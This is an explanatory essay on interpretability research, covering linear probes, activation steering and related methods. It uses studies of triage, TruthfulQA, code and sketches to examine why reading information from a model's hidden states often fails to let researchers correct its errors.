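# When reading a model's internal knowledge does not give the power to correct it

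## What does it mean to read a model's internal state, and to correct it?

Researchers read a language model's internal state to find out what information it carries, and they change that state while the model runs to alter what it writes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran 400 short patient cases through Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, and it separated the dangerous cases from the harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model's own replies missed 79 of the 144 dangers.

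Much policy assumes that whoever can see such an error can also fix it. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to notice malfunctions. Basu and colleagues point out that such a rule does little good if noticing a malfunction doesn't lead to correcting it.

### Hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one after another. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so a 100-token message produces about ten million numbers.

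*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original list of numbers and everything earlier layers have added. What a layer adds stays available until a later layer cancels it, which helps explain why a classifier can find so much information in the middle layers. But each part of a layer reads only particular directions in the stream, so information can be present without having much effect on later layers or the output.

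### Reading: probes and how to score them

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a labelled property from hidden states. To build one, a researcher takes a set of texts that people have labelled, say as dangerous or harmless, runs the model over each text, and saves the hidden state *h* from one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. A standard fitting procedure then looks for weights *w*, one for each entry of *h*, and a constant *b* that make the score *w·h + b* high for the dangerous texts and low for the harmless ones. (The product *w·h* multiplies each weight by the matching entry of *h* and adds up the results.) Fitting the probe does not change the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the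 network.

A high score on the training texts means nothing by itself, because a linear classifier with 3,584 weights can fit almost any labelling of only 400 texts, even a random one. Researchers therefore score a probe on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it. Basu and colleagues split the cases into five parts, fitted the probe on four, scored it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been held out once. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it on held-out examples.

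The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three dangerous messages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine pairs of one dangerous and one harmless message, the dangerous message scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The triage probe reached 0.982.

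AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all six scores were divided by ten, it would still be 0.89, but a rule that raises an alarm above 0.5 would never raise one. This makes it awkward to compare a probe's AUROC with the share of dangers that the model reported, which was 45% for Qwen. Basu and colleagues subtract that share from the AUROC and get a gap of 53 percentage points. The gap is real, but that figure for its size mixes two scales.

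Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Decodable but Not Actionable*. They gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two shapes in a sketch relate, with eight options such as "parallel" and "tangent". They tested the probes and the models' own answers on the same pairs and options, and scored both by macro-F1, which averages performance over the options. Guessing would score about 0.125. The probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, and the models' own answers between 0.028 and 0.344. The comparison still favours the probes, because they were trained on thousands of labelled pairs while the models were given no examples.

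### Changing: steering and its strength

Activation steering changes hidden states while the model runs. In its plainest form it replaces *h* with

*h′ = h + a·v*

where *v* is a fixed list of numbers as long as *h*, the steering direction, and *a* is a single number, the strength. The later layers then carry on from *h′* as if the earlier ones had produced it.

The most common choice for *v* is the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of one class minus that of the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that one example from each class can be enough. They subtracted the hidden states for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's hidden states while it continued the words "I hate you because". The steered model produced a declaration of love, whereas the unsteered model had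 produced an insult.

Another choice for *v* is the probe's own weights, *w*. Adding *a·w* to the hidden state always raises the probe's score by *a* times *w·w*, but only an experiment can show whether the model's behaviour changes with it. A researcher can also take *v* from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each hidden state with a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and some features correspond to a recognisable topic.

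If the steering strength *a* is too small, the text doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, encountered this problem while building an art installation in which a small Llama model endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*. An artist rated the novella's 529 paragraphs from calm to hurricane, and the mean difference between the calmest and stormiest paragraphs served as the steering direction. Steering changed how stormy the text was, but with the ordinary method it also raised the share of passages that an AI judge marked as broken from 50% to 65%. One broken passage mostly repeats the word "sailors". The team could not rely on their probe to choose the right strength, because a probe for storminess may well give gibberish the highest score.

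### Three other tools

The logit lens is a way to read a model's hidden states without labels. It applies the model's output layer to an earlier hidden state to show which tokens already score highest at that depth. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state for "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though later layers can still change this ranking.

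Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of saving a state while the model reads "The Louvre is in" and inserting it while the model reads "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the inserted state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Patching a state from a working run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching a state from a failing run into a working one tests whether the original state was necessary, and neither result implies the other.

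Concept erasure removes the component of hidden states that carries a property and leaves the rest as intact as it can. The method in *LEACE* (2023) removes the difference between the classes' average hidden states. *LEACE* proves that these averages are equal exactly when no linear classifier, judged by the usual training losses, can beat a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that some linear scores can still have an AUROC above 0.5 when the averages are equal, so whether a property counts as erased depends partly on the test.

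### Monitorability, steerability and four separate claims

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a property of the model from the available evidence. For a probe, that evidence is the hidden states. Researchers also use the word for how well people can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A property that is easy to detect in one kind of evidence may be hard to detect in the other.

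Steerability is how reliably a change to the hidden states produces the intended behaviour without unwanted changes. The definition has two halves, and they match two of the criteria that Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, propose for any method of adapting a model: reliability, meaning that the effect holds up across similar inputs and repeated trials, and specificity, meaning that it does not spill over into unrelated behaviour. Where answers are simply right or wrong, counting is enough to test both. A correction is a wrong answer that the intervention makes right, and a disruption is a right answer that it makes wrong. Twenty of each amount to a lot of change and no improvement. Any change to behaviour that the researcher did not mean to touch is a side effect. (Control engineers draw a related line between observability and controllability.)

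These terms let us distinguish four claims that people often conflate when discussing interpretability. We will use danger in a patient's message as the example property.

1. The property is decodable: a probe recovers it from the hidden states of messages it has not met before.
2. The model uses it: in ordinary running, this information makes a difference to the reply.
3. Changing it changes behaviour: when someone steers along the direction for danger, the replies come out differently.
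4. Changing it corrects the error: the missed dangers turn into alarms, and the replies that were already right stay right.

A probe can pick up information that has no influence on the reply, so decoding information from a hidden state does not show that the model uses it. *LEACE* acknowledges that it is often vague what "using" a concept means, and offers only a minimum condition, that the outputs must carry some information about the concept. Changing the output by steering a hidden state does not establish use either, because steering can drive the state to values that no ordinary text would produce, and the model's reaction to those may reveal little about how it normally arrives at an answer. A change in behaviour is also not necessarily a correction. An intervention that makes the model call every message an emergency would catch the dangers it had missed, but it would also raise false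 alarms on routine messages such as requests for repeat prescriptions.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) already sorted the evidence along similar lines. A readout alone provides correlation. Manipulation means stimulating or suppressing the internal activity and watching for an effect. Termination removes the activity to test whether performance depends on it, and recovery restores it to test whether it is sufficient. All four bear on whether an internal state matters, but the scheme has no separate category for weighing corrections against disruptions, which anyone trying to repair a model needs to do.

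### "Knowledge", "belief" and "intention"

The triage probe predicted the labels that three physicians gave the cases, using the hidden states that Qwen computed from each case's text. This does not establish that the model knew about the dangers and kept quiet. The information was already in the text, and the layers put it into a form that a linear classifier can use.

Probes can also read some information from networks that have learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio trained probes to recognise handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% once the image had passed through layers whose weights were still random. Liang and colleagues also probed for whether a whole sketch has too few constraints, too many or just enough. The probes scored 0.676 to 0.690 on networks with random weights and 0.718 to 0.739 on the trained models. A random network has learned no geometry, so most of the trained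 models' score cannot be evidence that they have.

"Knowledge" is defensible here in the thin sense that a readout can recover the information. A "belief" ordinarily has to do more. It must stay the same when the question is rephrased, and it must guide what the model does. An "intention" requires still more, because it must concern a future act and help bring that act about. A probe trained on labels cannot by itself show that a model has either a belief or an intention, because it does not test what the state does.

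Labels are also harder to obtain for a model's intentions than for facts about a case. A physician can decide whether a case is dangerous by examining it, but there is no comparable way to check whether a model intended to deceive. Labellers have to rely on the model's instructions or its conduct, and the probe learns to predict whatever they relied on. Even a harmless label can be subjective. The *Typhoon* probe uses one artist's judgment of what counts as a storm, and when he rated some of Conrad's passages again, out of order, his new ratings correlated with his old ones at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

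Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get round the labels. They put "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks and looked for them through logic. Each yes-or-no question becomes two statements, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and the probe assigns them probabilities *p⁺* and *p⁻* of being true. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

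*[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises assigning one half to each answer. Averaged over five models, the resulting probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The more telling test placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on the same model stayed at around 83%.

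So something in the hidden states tracked the right answers better than the output did. It is less clear whether this counts as knowledge, since truth need not be the only feature that behaves consistently under negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a version of this objection. It argues that, after removing the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No", the method implicitly assumes that the most prominent remaining difference is the knowledge it is meant to find, when it may be something else. The same doubt applies to Zou and colleagues' definition of honesty. They call a model truthful if its statements match the facts and honest if its statements match its internal beliefs. This distinction is sensible, but one can apply it only after deciding that the readout has found a belief.

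### The hope that a readout would double as a control

Alain and Bengio intended their probes for understanding and debugging image classifiers, and they made sure the probes never influenced the network. In 2022, Burns and colleagues suggested that a readout of a model's internal state might be more trustworthy than the model's own output. Work in 2023 went beyond reading hidden states to changing them. Turner and colleagues argued that models have abilities that prompts fail to bring out, and that adding a vector to the hidden states, a technique they called activation addition, might reach them. In one demonstration, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

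Zou and colleagues then combined reading and control in an approach they called representation engineering, and suggested that understanding internal states better might help people control them better. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat picked the right answer 32% of the time on average under standard scoring, while readouts of the same models' internal states were right 57% to 61% of the time. Interventions meant to make a model more honest raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

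There was a theoretical reason to expect that if we could read a model's internal state, we could also correct it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which Ostermann and colleagues treat as the basis of steering, a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states. The same direction could then be used both to read the concept and to change it. If danger is a direction, the dot product of a hidden state with that direction measures how strongly the state encodes danger, and adding the direction to the state makes it encode danger more strongly.

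Zou and colleagues warned that what works for reading representations "may not necessarily enable controlling them", and concluded that a reading method that also gives control deserves more trust than one that only predicts. Knowing where a model stores a concept doesn't reliably show where to edit it, either. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers can have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept and still find that they can alter the model's knowledge of it by editing a different part.

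## How often can errors be corrected from what is read inside the model?

Researchers have tried to steer models away from errors in trivia, medical triage, engineering drawings and computer code. Their results range from a doubling of truthful answers to no corrections. The spread reflects both real differences in how well steering worked and differences in how the researchers ran and scored the tests.

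### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, reported the best-known success. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions, each with several true and false answers, which gave them 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. They ran LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on every pair and trained a separate probe on each attention head, a part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, on a head in layer 14, classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

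Li and colleagues report a difference of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and the model's own accuracy. But the probe and the model perform tasks of different difficulty. The probe judges whether a finished answer is true or false, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, while the model has to produce a true answer itself.

To steer the model, they ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept only the best ones. At every token the model generated, they added this to each chosen head's output:

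*α·σ·θ*

Here *θ* is the head's "truthful" direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and *α* is the strength of the push, which is the same for all heads. Multiplying by *σ* gives a smaller push to heads whose output varies less along that direction. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

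A model can score as perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA by replying "I have no comment" to every question, so the benchmark's main measure multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. Li and colleagues found that truthfulness traded off against helpfulness as they varied the strength of their intervention. They had no theory for choosing the strength, so they tried a range of values and advised users to do the same. The gains on three other benchmarks were smaller. Li and colleagues also wrote that the method alone was nowhere near enough to ensure truthful answers.

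The method has worked less well on newer models. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reran it on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where a model is right if it gives the true option the highest probability. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 32.9% on Llama 2 7B and stayed at about 35% on the 13B chat version, but fell from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) had Llama 2 7B Chat write out its answers, and found that steering raised truthfulness from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%.

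Both retests come from researchers proposing a rival method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own method. Still, the pattern makes some sense, because the large gains came on models that started out answering badly, and chat training may already have produced most of the improvement the intervention could offer. According to *Steering When Necessary* (2025), another weakness is that the method pushes every answer equally hard, including those that were already right. A variant that adjusts the strength for each answer and leaves apparently correct ones alone scored far higher.

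### KAPPA: steering the choice towards the knowledge

The strongest recent success is KAPPA, a method from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026). It uses two probes trained on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model is about to choose. Each probe has one list of weights per option, so it produces four scores for a question with four options.

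Suppose that, for options A and B, the knowledge probe gives scores of 1 and 3 while the prediction probe gives 4 and 2. The model is heading for A, although its hidden state favours B. KAPPA makes the smallest change to the hidden state after which the prediction probe also gives 1 and 3:

*h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(k − p)*

The columns of *P* are the prediction probe's weights, and *k* and *p* are the two sets of scores. The factor *(PᵀP)⁻¹* corrects for any overlap between the columns. If the columns were at right angles and of length 1, the change would be three steps back along A's direction and one step forward along B's. Two more settings can exaggerate the knowledge scores before the method copies them.

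Ordinary steering adds the same vector for every question, whereas KAPPA computes a new change for each hidden state. It uses the directions that encode the right answer to compute the correction, then applies it along the directions that track the model's choice.

On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, KAPPA raised accuracy on a four-option version of TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, compared with 62.3% for ordinary mean-difference steering. The knowledge probe scored 76.3%, so KAPPA closed about 86% of the gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's. On questions about age stereotypes from the BBQ benchmark, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 76.8%. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct improved less on TruthfulQA, from 58.8% to 64.1%, which closed about a quarter of the gap to its probe's 80.1%.

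These are net figures, because the main results don't separate corrections from disruptions. The results also don't include a random direction as a control. The knowledge probe was right more often than the steered Llama, so using the probe's answers to these questions would have been more accurate than steering the model.

It is also unclear what the knowledge probe learned. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on several hundred such questions could learn to answer "undetermined" more often without using any more information about the people in them. Probes that had found general knowledge should also work on other benchmarks, but when Park and colleagues trained them on one benchmark and steered on another, the benefit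 usually disappeared, with exceptions between similar tasks such as TruthfulQA and BBQ.

When Qwen wrote its own answers instead of picking from options, steering raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 41.7% to 44.2%. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, Qwen got 91.6% of problems right when it could write freely but only 47.8% when it had to pick an option. In the multiple-choice setting, its knowledge probe got 50.3% and KAPPA reached at most 49.6%. Qwen's errors there came mostly from having to choose before it had worked out the answer, rather than from failing to use knowledge in its hidden states.

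Park and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation of the gap. Each probe's weight vectors span a small subspace of the hidden state. The average angle between the two probes' subspaces is 60° to 80° in the middle layers and approaches 90° in the later layers, about the same as between two random subspaces. The same hidden state therefore encodes both the right answer and the coming choice, but in nearly unrelated directions. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model tended to disagree more when the angle was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen correlation was not statistically significant.

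I would not treat that correlation as an explanation. Two linear probes that give the same outputs on the same hidden states will tend to have similar weights, so some link between disagreement and angle follows from how the probes are built. The steering result is better evidence, because moving the state along the prediction axes changes the choice.

### Four attempts to correct a triage model

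The most discussed failure comes from a triage study by Basu and colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 79 of 144 dangers, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.982. The team tried four ways to get the model to flag the dangers it had missed.

The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has a concept bottleneck: part of its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, each with an activation between 0 and 1 that a user can overwrite. For each case, the team set the 20 concepts most associated with that kind of hazard to a fixed value. The best value was zero, which switches the concepts off. This corrected 17 misses and disrupted 25 detections. Switching off random concepts did about the same, so the corrections did not come from the hazard concepts helping the model recognize danger.

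The second method used a sparse autoencoder the team trained on layer 14 of Qwen. Of its features, 3,695 were associated with hazardous cases. The team took the top 20 and held them at the level they normally reach in cases the model gets right, then at twice that level. No reply changed from a miss to an alarm or the reverse.

For the third, they used the logit lens to look for words such as "911" and "emergency" at each layer. Even at the last layer, in cases where Qwen did raise the alarm, these words ranked around 13,000th among 152,064 tokens. Their ranks differed most clearly between caught and missed dangers at layer 22, so the team intervened there by adding the mean difference between the two groups' hidden states. They call this activation patching, though it doesn't copy a state from another run.

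The fourth method adds a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, where the danger probe worked best. This vector is again the mean difference between caught and missed dangers, so the last two methods are nearly the same experiment, run one layer apart.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections disrupted | Random control (corrected, disrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
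| Autoencoder features raised (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Difference vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Difference vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Difference vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Difference vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The last row is the best result, a net gain of 15 cases. It would raise the share of dangers Qwen catches from 45% to 56%. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, the vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction corrected 3 and disrupted 9, so the vector probably carries something useful.

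### Testing the triage result

The headline gap of 53 points mixes two scales, so plain accuracy is a fairer measure. The layer-23 probe classified 96% of the 400 cases correctly, while Qwen's replies were right on 281 (70%), a gap of 26 points.

Part of the probe's advantage may come from the source of the cases. Physicians wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 are real messages from Medicaid patients. The physician-written set contains 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases are real messages. A classifier that used only the source of each text would get an AUROC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 80%, well above Qwen's. Invented cases and real messages surely differ in style, and a linear probe could easily detect the difference. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing of the text.

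Basu and colleagues do not report how well the probe did within each source, but the counts give a rough lower bound. There are 36,864 ways to pair a danger with a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe misordered about 660 of them. In 8,976 pairs, physicians wrote both cases, so the source can't help the probe tell them apart. Even if every mistake fell among these pairs, the probe would have ordered about 92% of them correctly. The source therefore can't fully explain the probe's performance, at least for the written cases. The guarantee is much weaker for the real messages, which are what a hospital would care about. They contain only 12 dangers, which makes 2,256 pairs, and the same reasoning gives a lower bound of about 70%.

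Qwen's score is less reliable than the probe's because the team searched each reply for set phrases to decide whether it had raised an alarm. "Call your doctor" counted, but "contact the patient's healthcare provider" did not. The list also lacked "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of a recommended action. With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 "misses" were replies that had recommended action in other words. Basu and colleagues argue that the flaw affects steered and unsteered replies alike, but that is true only if steering doesn't change the wording. Some of the 19 corrections could be replies that gave the same advice as before and happened to use a listed phrase.

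A deeper problem is that none of the four methods pushed along the direction that the 0.982 probe reads. That probe separates dangerous messages from harmless ones. The steering vector instead separates dangers that Qwen caught from dangers that it missed, which is harder to read from the model (AUROC 0.814). The two directions are 60° apart, so the study doesn't show what adding the danger direction itself would have done.

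The autoencoder's complete lack of effect is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But passing a hidden state through an autoencoder and back loses some information, and that loss alone should alter a few of the 144 replies. None changed, including with random features and at double strength, so it seems more likely that the intervention was too weak to matter or never reached the model. The autoencoder was also poor. It learned from only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse.

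A change in how tokens were chosen may also explain the even scores at strength 1 (five corrected and five disrupted, six and six, seven and seven for a random direction). The team generated the original replies by random sampling, but in the two difference-vector experiments the steered model always took the most likely token. That change could correct a handful of borderline replies and disrupt a handful of others even without steering.

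Finally, the paper gives no figures for false alarms under steering. Unsteered, Qwen raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. The vector pushes hidden states towards those that came before an alarm, so it should produce more alarms on harmless and dangerous cases alike, but the net gain of 15 counts only the dangerous cases. The team also built the vector from the same 144 cases they tested it on, which tends to inflate the result. Steering along this vector probably helped a little, but its effect on false alarms is unknown.

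### Sketches, code, logic puzzles and trivia

Liang and colleagues probed models that were asked how two shapes in an engineering sketch relate, then tested steering on three models. They took pairs of shapes with no constraint between them and added the mean difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" to try to change the answer to "parallel". This tested control rather than correction, since the changed answer would be a new error. At the highest steering strength, the answer changed to "parallel" in 0% to 7% of cases, about as often as with random directions (0.5% to 8.2%). When they tried to change the models' answers about whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, none changed as intended.

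Then they fine-tuned the same models on just 400 labelled pairs, using LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small additions to the weights. The models' scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70, about the same as the best probes. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had raised one of these models' scores only from 0.09 to 0.14.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new features as well as a new way to use old ones, so Liang and colleagues do not claim that it connected existing knowledge to the output. A conventional classifier that saw only the shapes' coordinates reached at most 0.48 with the same 400 pairs, and about 0.70 with far more data. So the hidden states made the relation easier to learn from few examples, but the relation was already in the input.

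A failed test gives computer code an unambiguous label. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Across six models, probes could tell programs that passed their tests from programs that failed, with peak AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty couldn't explain these scores. The AUROC was still 0.67 when the passing and failing versions differed by an edit as small as changing "<" to "<=".

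One of the models, DiffuCoder-7B, passed 43.3% of its tasks without steering. Steering it in the "pass" direction lowered that to 38.8%, and steering it in the "fail" direction lowered it to 29.8%. With ten random directions of the same size, the average was 42.9%. In a second experiment on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards "pass", and 5 when steered towards "fail".

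This lopsided result is more informative than a null result. The direction clearly affects the model's output, since pushing the wrong way along it does far more damage than a random push, but it can't be used to repair errors. Miglani and colleagues suggest this is because programs fail for different reasons, such as a wrong boundary condition or a missing line, and a single direction for "correct" contains neither fix. I find this convincing, and it would apply to any task with many ways to be wrong.

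Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made perhaps the most persistent attempt to correct errors from what is read inside the model. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model stated an answer, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. The same prediction based on the model's confidence in its own tokens had an AUROC of 0.515. Some of the probe's predictive power came from recognising hard puzzles, but when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe still ranked the right one higher 74% of the time.

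Kirin then tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction:

- the probe's weights, and a rescaled version of them
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score, meaning the direction in which the score rises fastest
- three small networks trained to produce a useful push, the last by rewarding it when the model got the answer right

The text changed, but success rates did not consistently improve. The network trained by reward kept improving during training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. These tests were small, and Kirin points out that the directions came from older probes, not from the one that reads the early reasoning.

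The broadest negative claim is the one I trust least. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions each and trained probes to predict wrong answers. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. They then took the mean difference between activations for right and wrong answers at one layer and added it on the last token before the answer, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

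Every model had well over a hundred wrong answers to correct. Roy and colleagues say that the correction rate stayed at 0% even when the models picked tokens partly at random, which should have corrected a few answers by luck. The steering or the scoring may therefore have been broken. They also did not test random directions or count disruptions, either of which might have shown whether the steering had any effect. They acknowledge that steering at a single layer and a single token may have been too little.

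Unanswerable questions show a similar gap, though nobody has yet tried to close it in this case. In an informal experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Yet the model declined to answer 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so the property the probe found was not what made it decline. The unanswerable questions it answered even scored as slightly more unanswerable on the probe than the ones it declined.

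### How common is the gap?

Most of these studies chose a task on which a model does badly, so they are a poor guide to how often a probe is more accurate than the model. The best evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who tested two models on 11 benchmarks before choosing which benchmarks to use for steering. The probe beat the model by more than five percentage points in 7 of the 22 comparisons, and five of those seven were on truthfulness or social bias. On tests of school science, social science and medical research, the probe and the model scored within a point of each other. Large gaps seem specific to particular tasks, especially those where a model's tendencies lead it to a wrong answer, such as giving a definite reply when the text doesn't support one.

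The models used in the steering tests are also small by current standards. They range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters, mostly around 7 or 8 billion, and none is a leading commercial system. The gap between the probe and the model may narrow with size, since on TruthfulQA the probe beat Qwen3 4B by 22 points but Qwen3 14B by 14. KAPPA still raised the larger model's accuracy from 71.6% to 77.7%.

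Selective publication probably distorts the evidence in both directions. Someone who invents a steering method needs to show an improvement, and can usually find one by trying enough layers and strengths. Since early 2026, failure to correct has also become a publishable finding, as titles like *Detection Without Correction* and *Decodable but Not Actionable* show. A researcher who finds that the probe and the model are equally accurate has little to report. The literature therefore probably overstates how common large gaps are, and it is weak evidence of how many of them steering could close. The triage study is the only 2026 study in which a steering vector corrected clearly more errors than a random push of the same size. It did so at strength 5, in a comparison that uses a single set of 144 cases and doesn't account for false alarms.

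## Why can the best direction for reading be a poor direction for steering?

Some of the failed corrections pushed a model's hidden states along a probe's weights, and others pushed them along the mean difference between two classes. These directions usually differ because a probe's weights must both detect the property and cancel other variation in the hidden states. The cancelling can turn the weights far away from the mean difference.

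### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best classifier gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Anyone who reads those weights as a map of the brain will wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors, and a surgeon who relied on that map might cut in the wrong place.

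Haufe and colleagues call the weights (1, −1) a filter, which extracts a signal from data. The matching pattern, (1, 0), describes how the signal shows up in the data by listing how much each reading changes when the brain signal changes. Probes are filters, but steering needs something closer to a pattern because it aims to move the hidden state to where it would be if the text had the property.

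### A worked example in two dimensions

A hidden state with two entries, *h₁* and *h₂*, is enough to show how large the mismatch can get. Suppose *h₁* is higher by 1 on average when a message is dangerous, while *h₂* has the same average for dangerous and harmless messages. Both entries share random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and each also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference is *Δμ* = (1, 0). The covariance matrix within each class, *Σ*, has the rows (4.25, 4) and (4, 4.25), where 4.25 is the variance of each entry (2² + 0.5²) and 4 is the variance of the shared noise.

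A probe with weights *w* gives each message the score *w·h*. The average scores of the two classes differ by *w·Δμ*, and the scores within a class have the variance *wᵀΣw*. If the noise is Gaussian, the AUROC depends only on the ratio

*w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)*

and the best probe makes this ratio as large as possible. At the maximum, a tiny change to *w* in any direction *v* must change the top and the bottom by the same proportion, which means that

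*v·Δμ / w·Δμ = vᵀΣw / wᵀΣw*

This can hold for every *v* only if *Σw* points along *Δμ*. The best probe is therefore

*w = Σ⁻¹Δμ*

up to a scale factor that doesn't affect the ranking. Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. When both classes have the same Gaussian noise, no other score has a higher AUROC, not even a nonlinear one.

In the example, *w* is proportional to (4.25, −4), which is (0.73, −0.69) when scaled to length 1. It nearly subtracts *h₂* from *h₁*, just as the brain classifier subtracts the heartbeat. Its AUROC is about 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the mean difference, which leaves all the shared noise in the score.

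Now suppose the model's tendency to raise an alarm depends on *h₁ + h₂*. A push of length 1 along the probe direction raises *h₁* by 0.73 and lowers *h₂* by 0.69, so the tendency changes by only 0.04. A push of the same length along the mean difference changes it by 1.0, more than twenty times as much.

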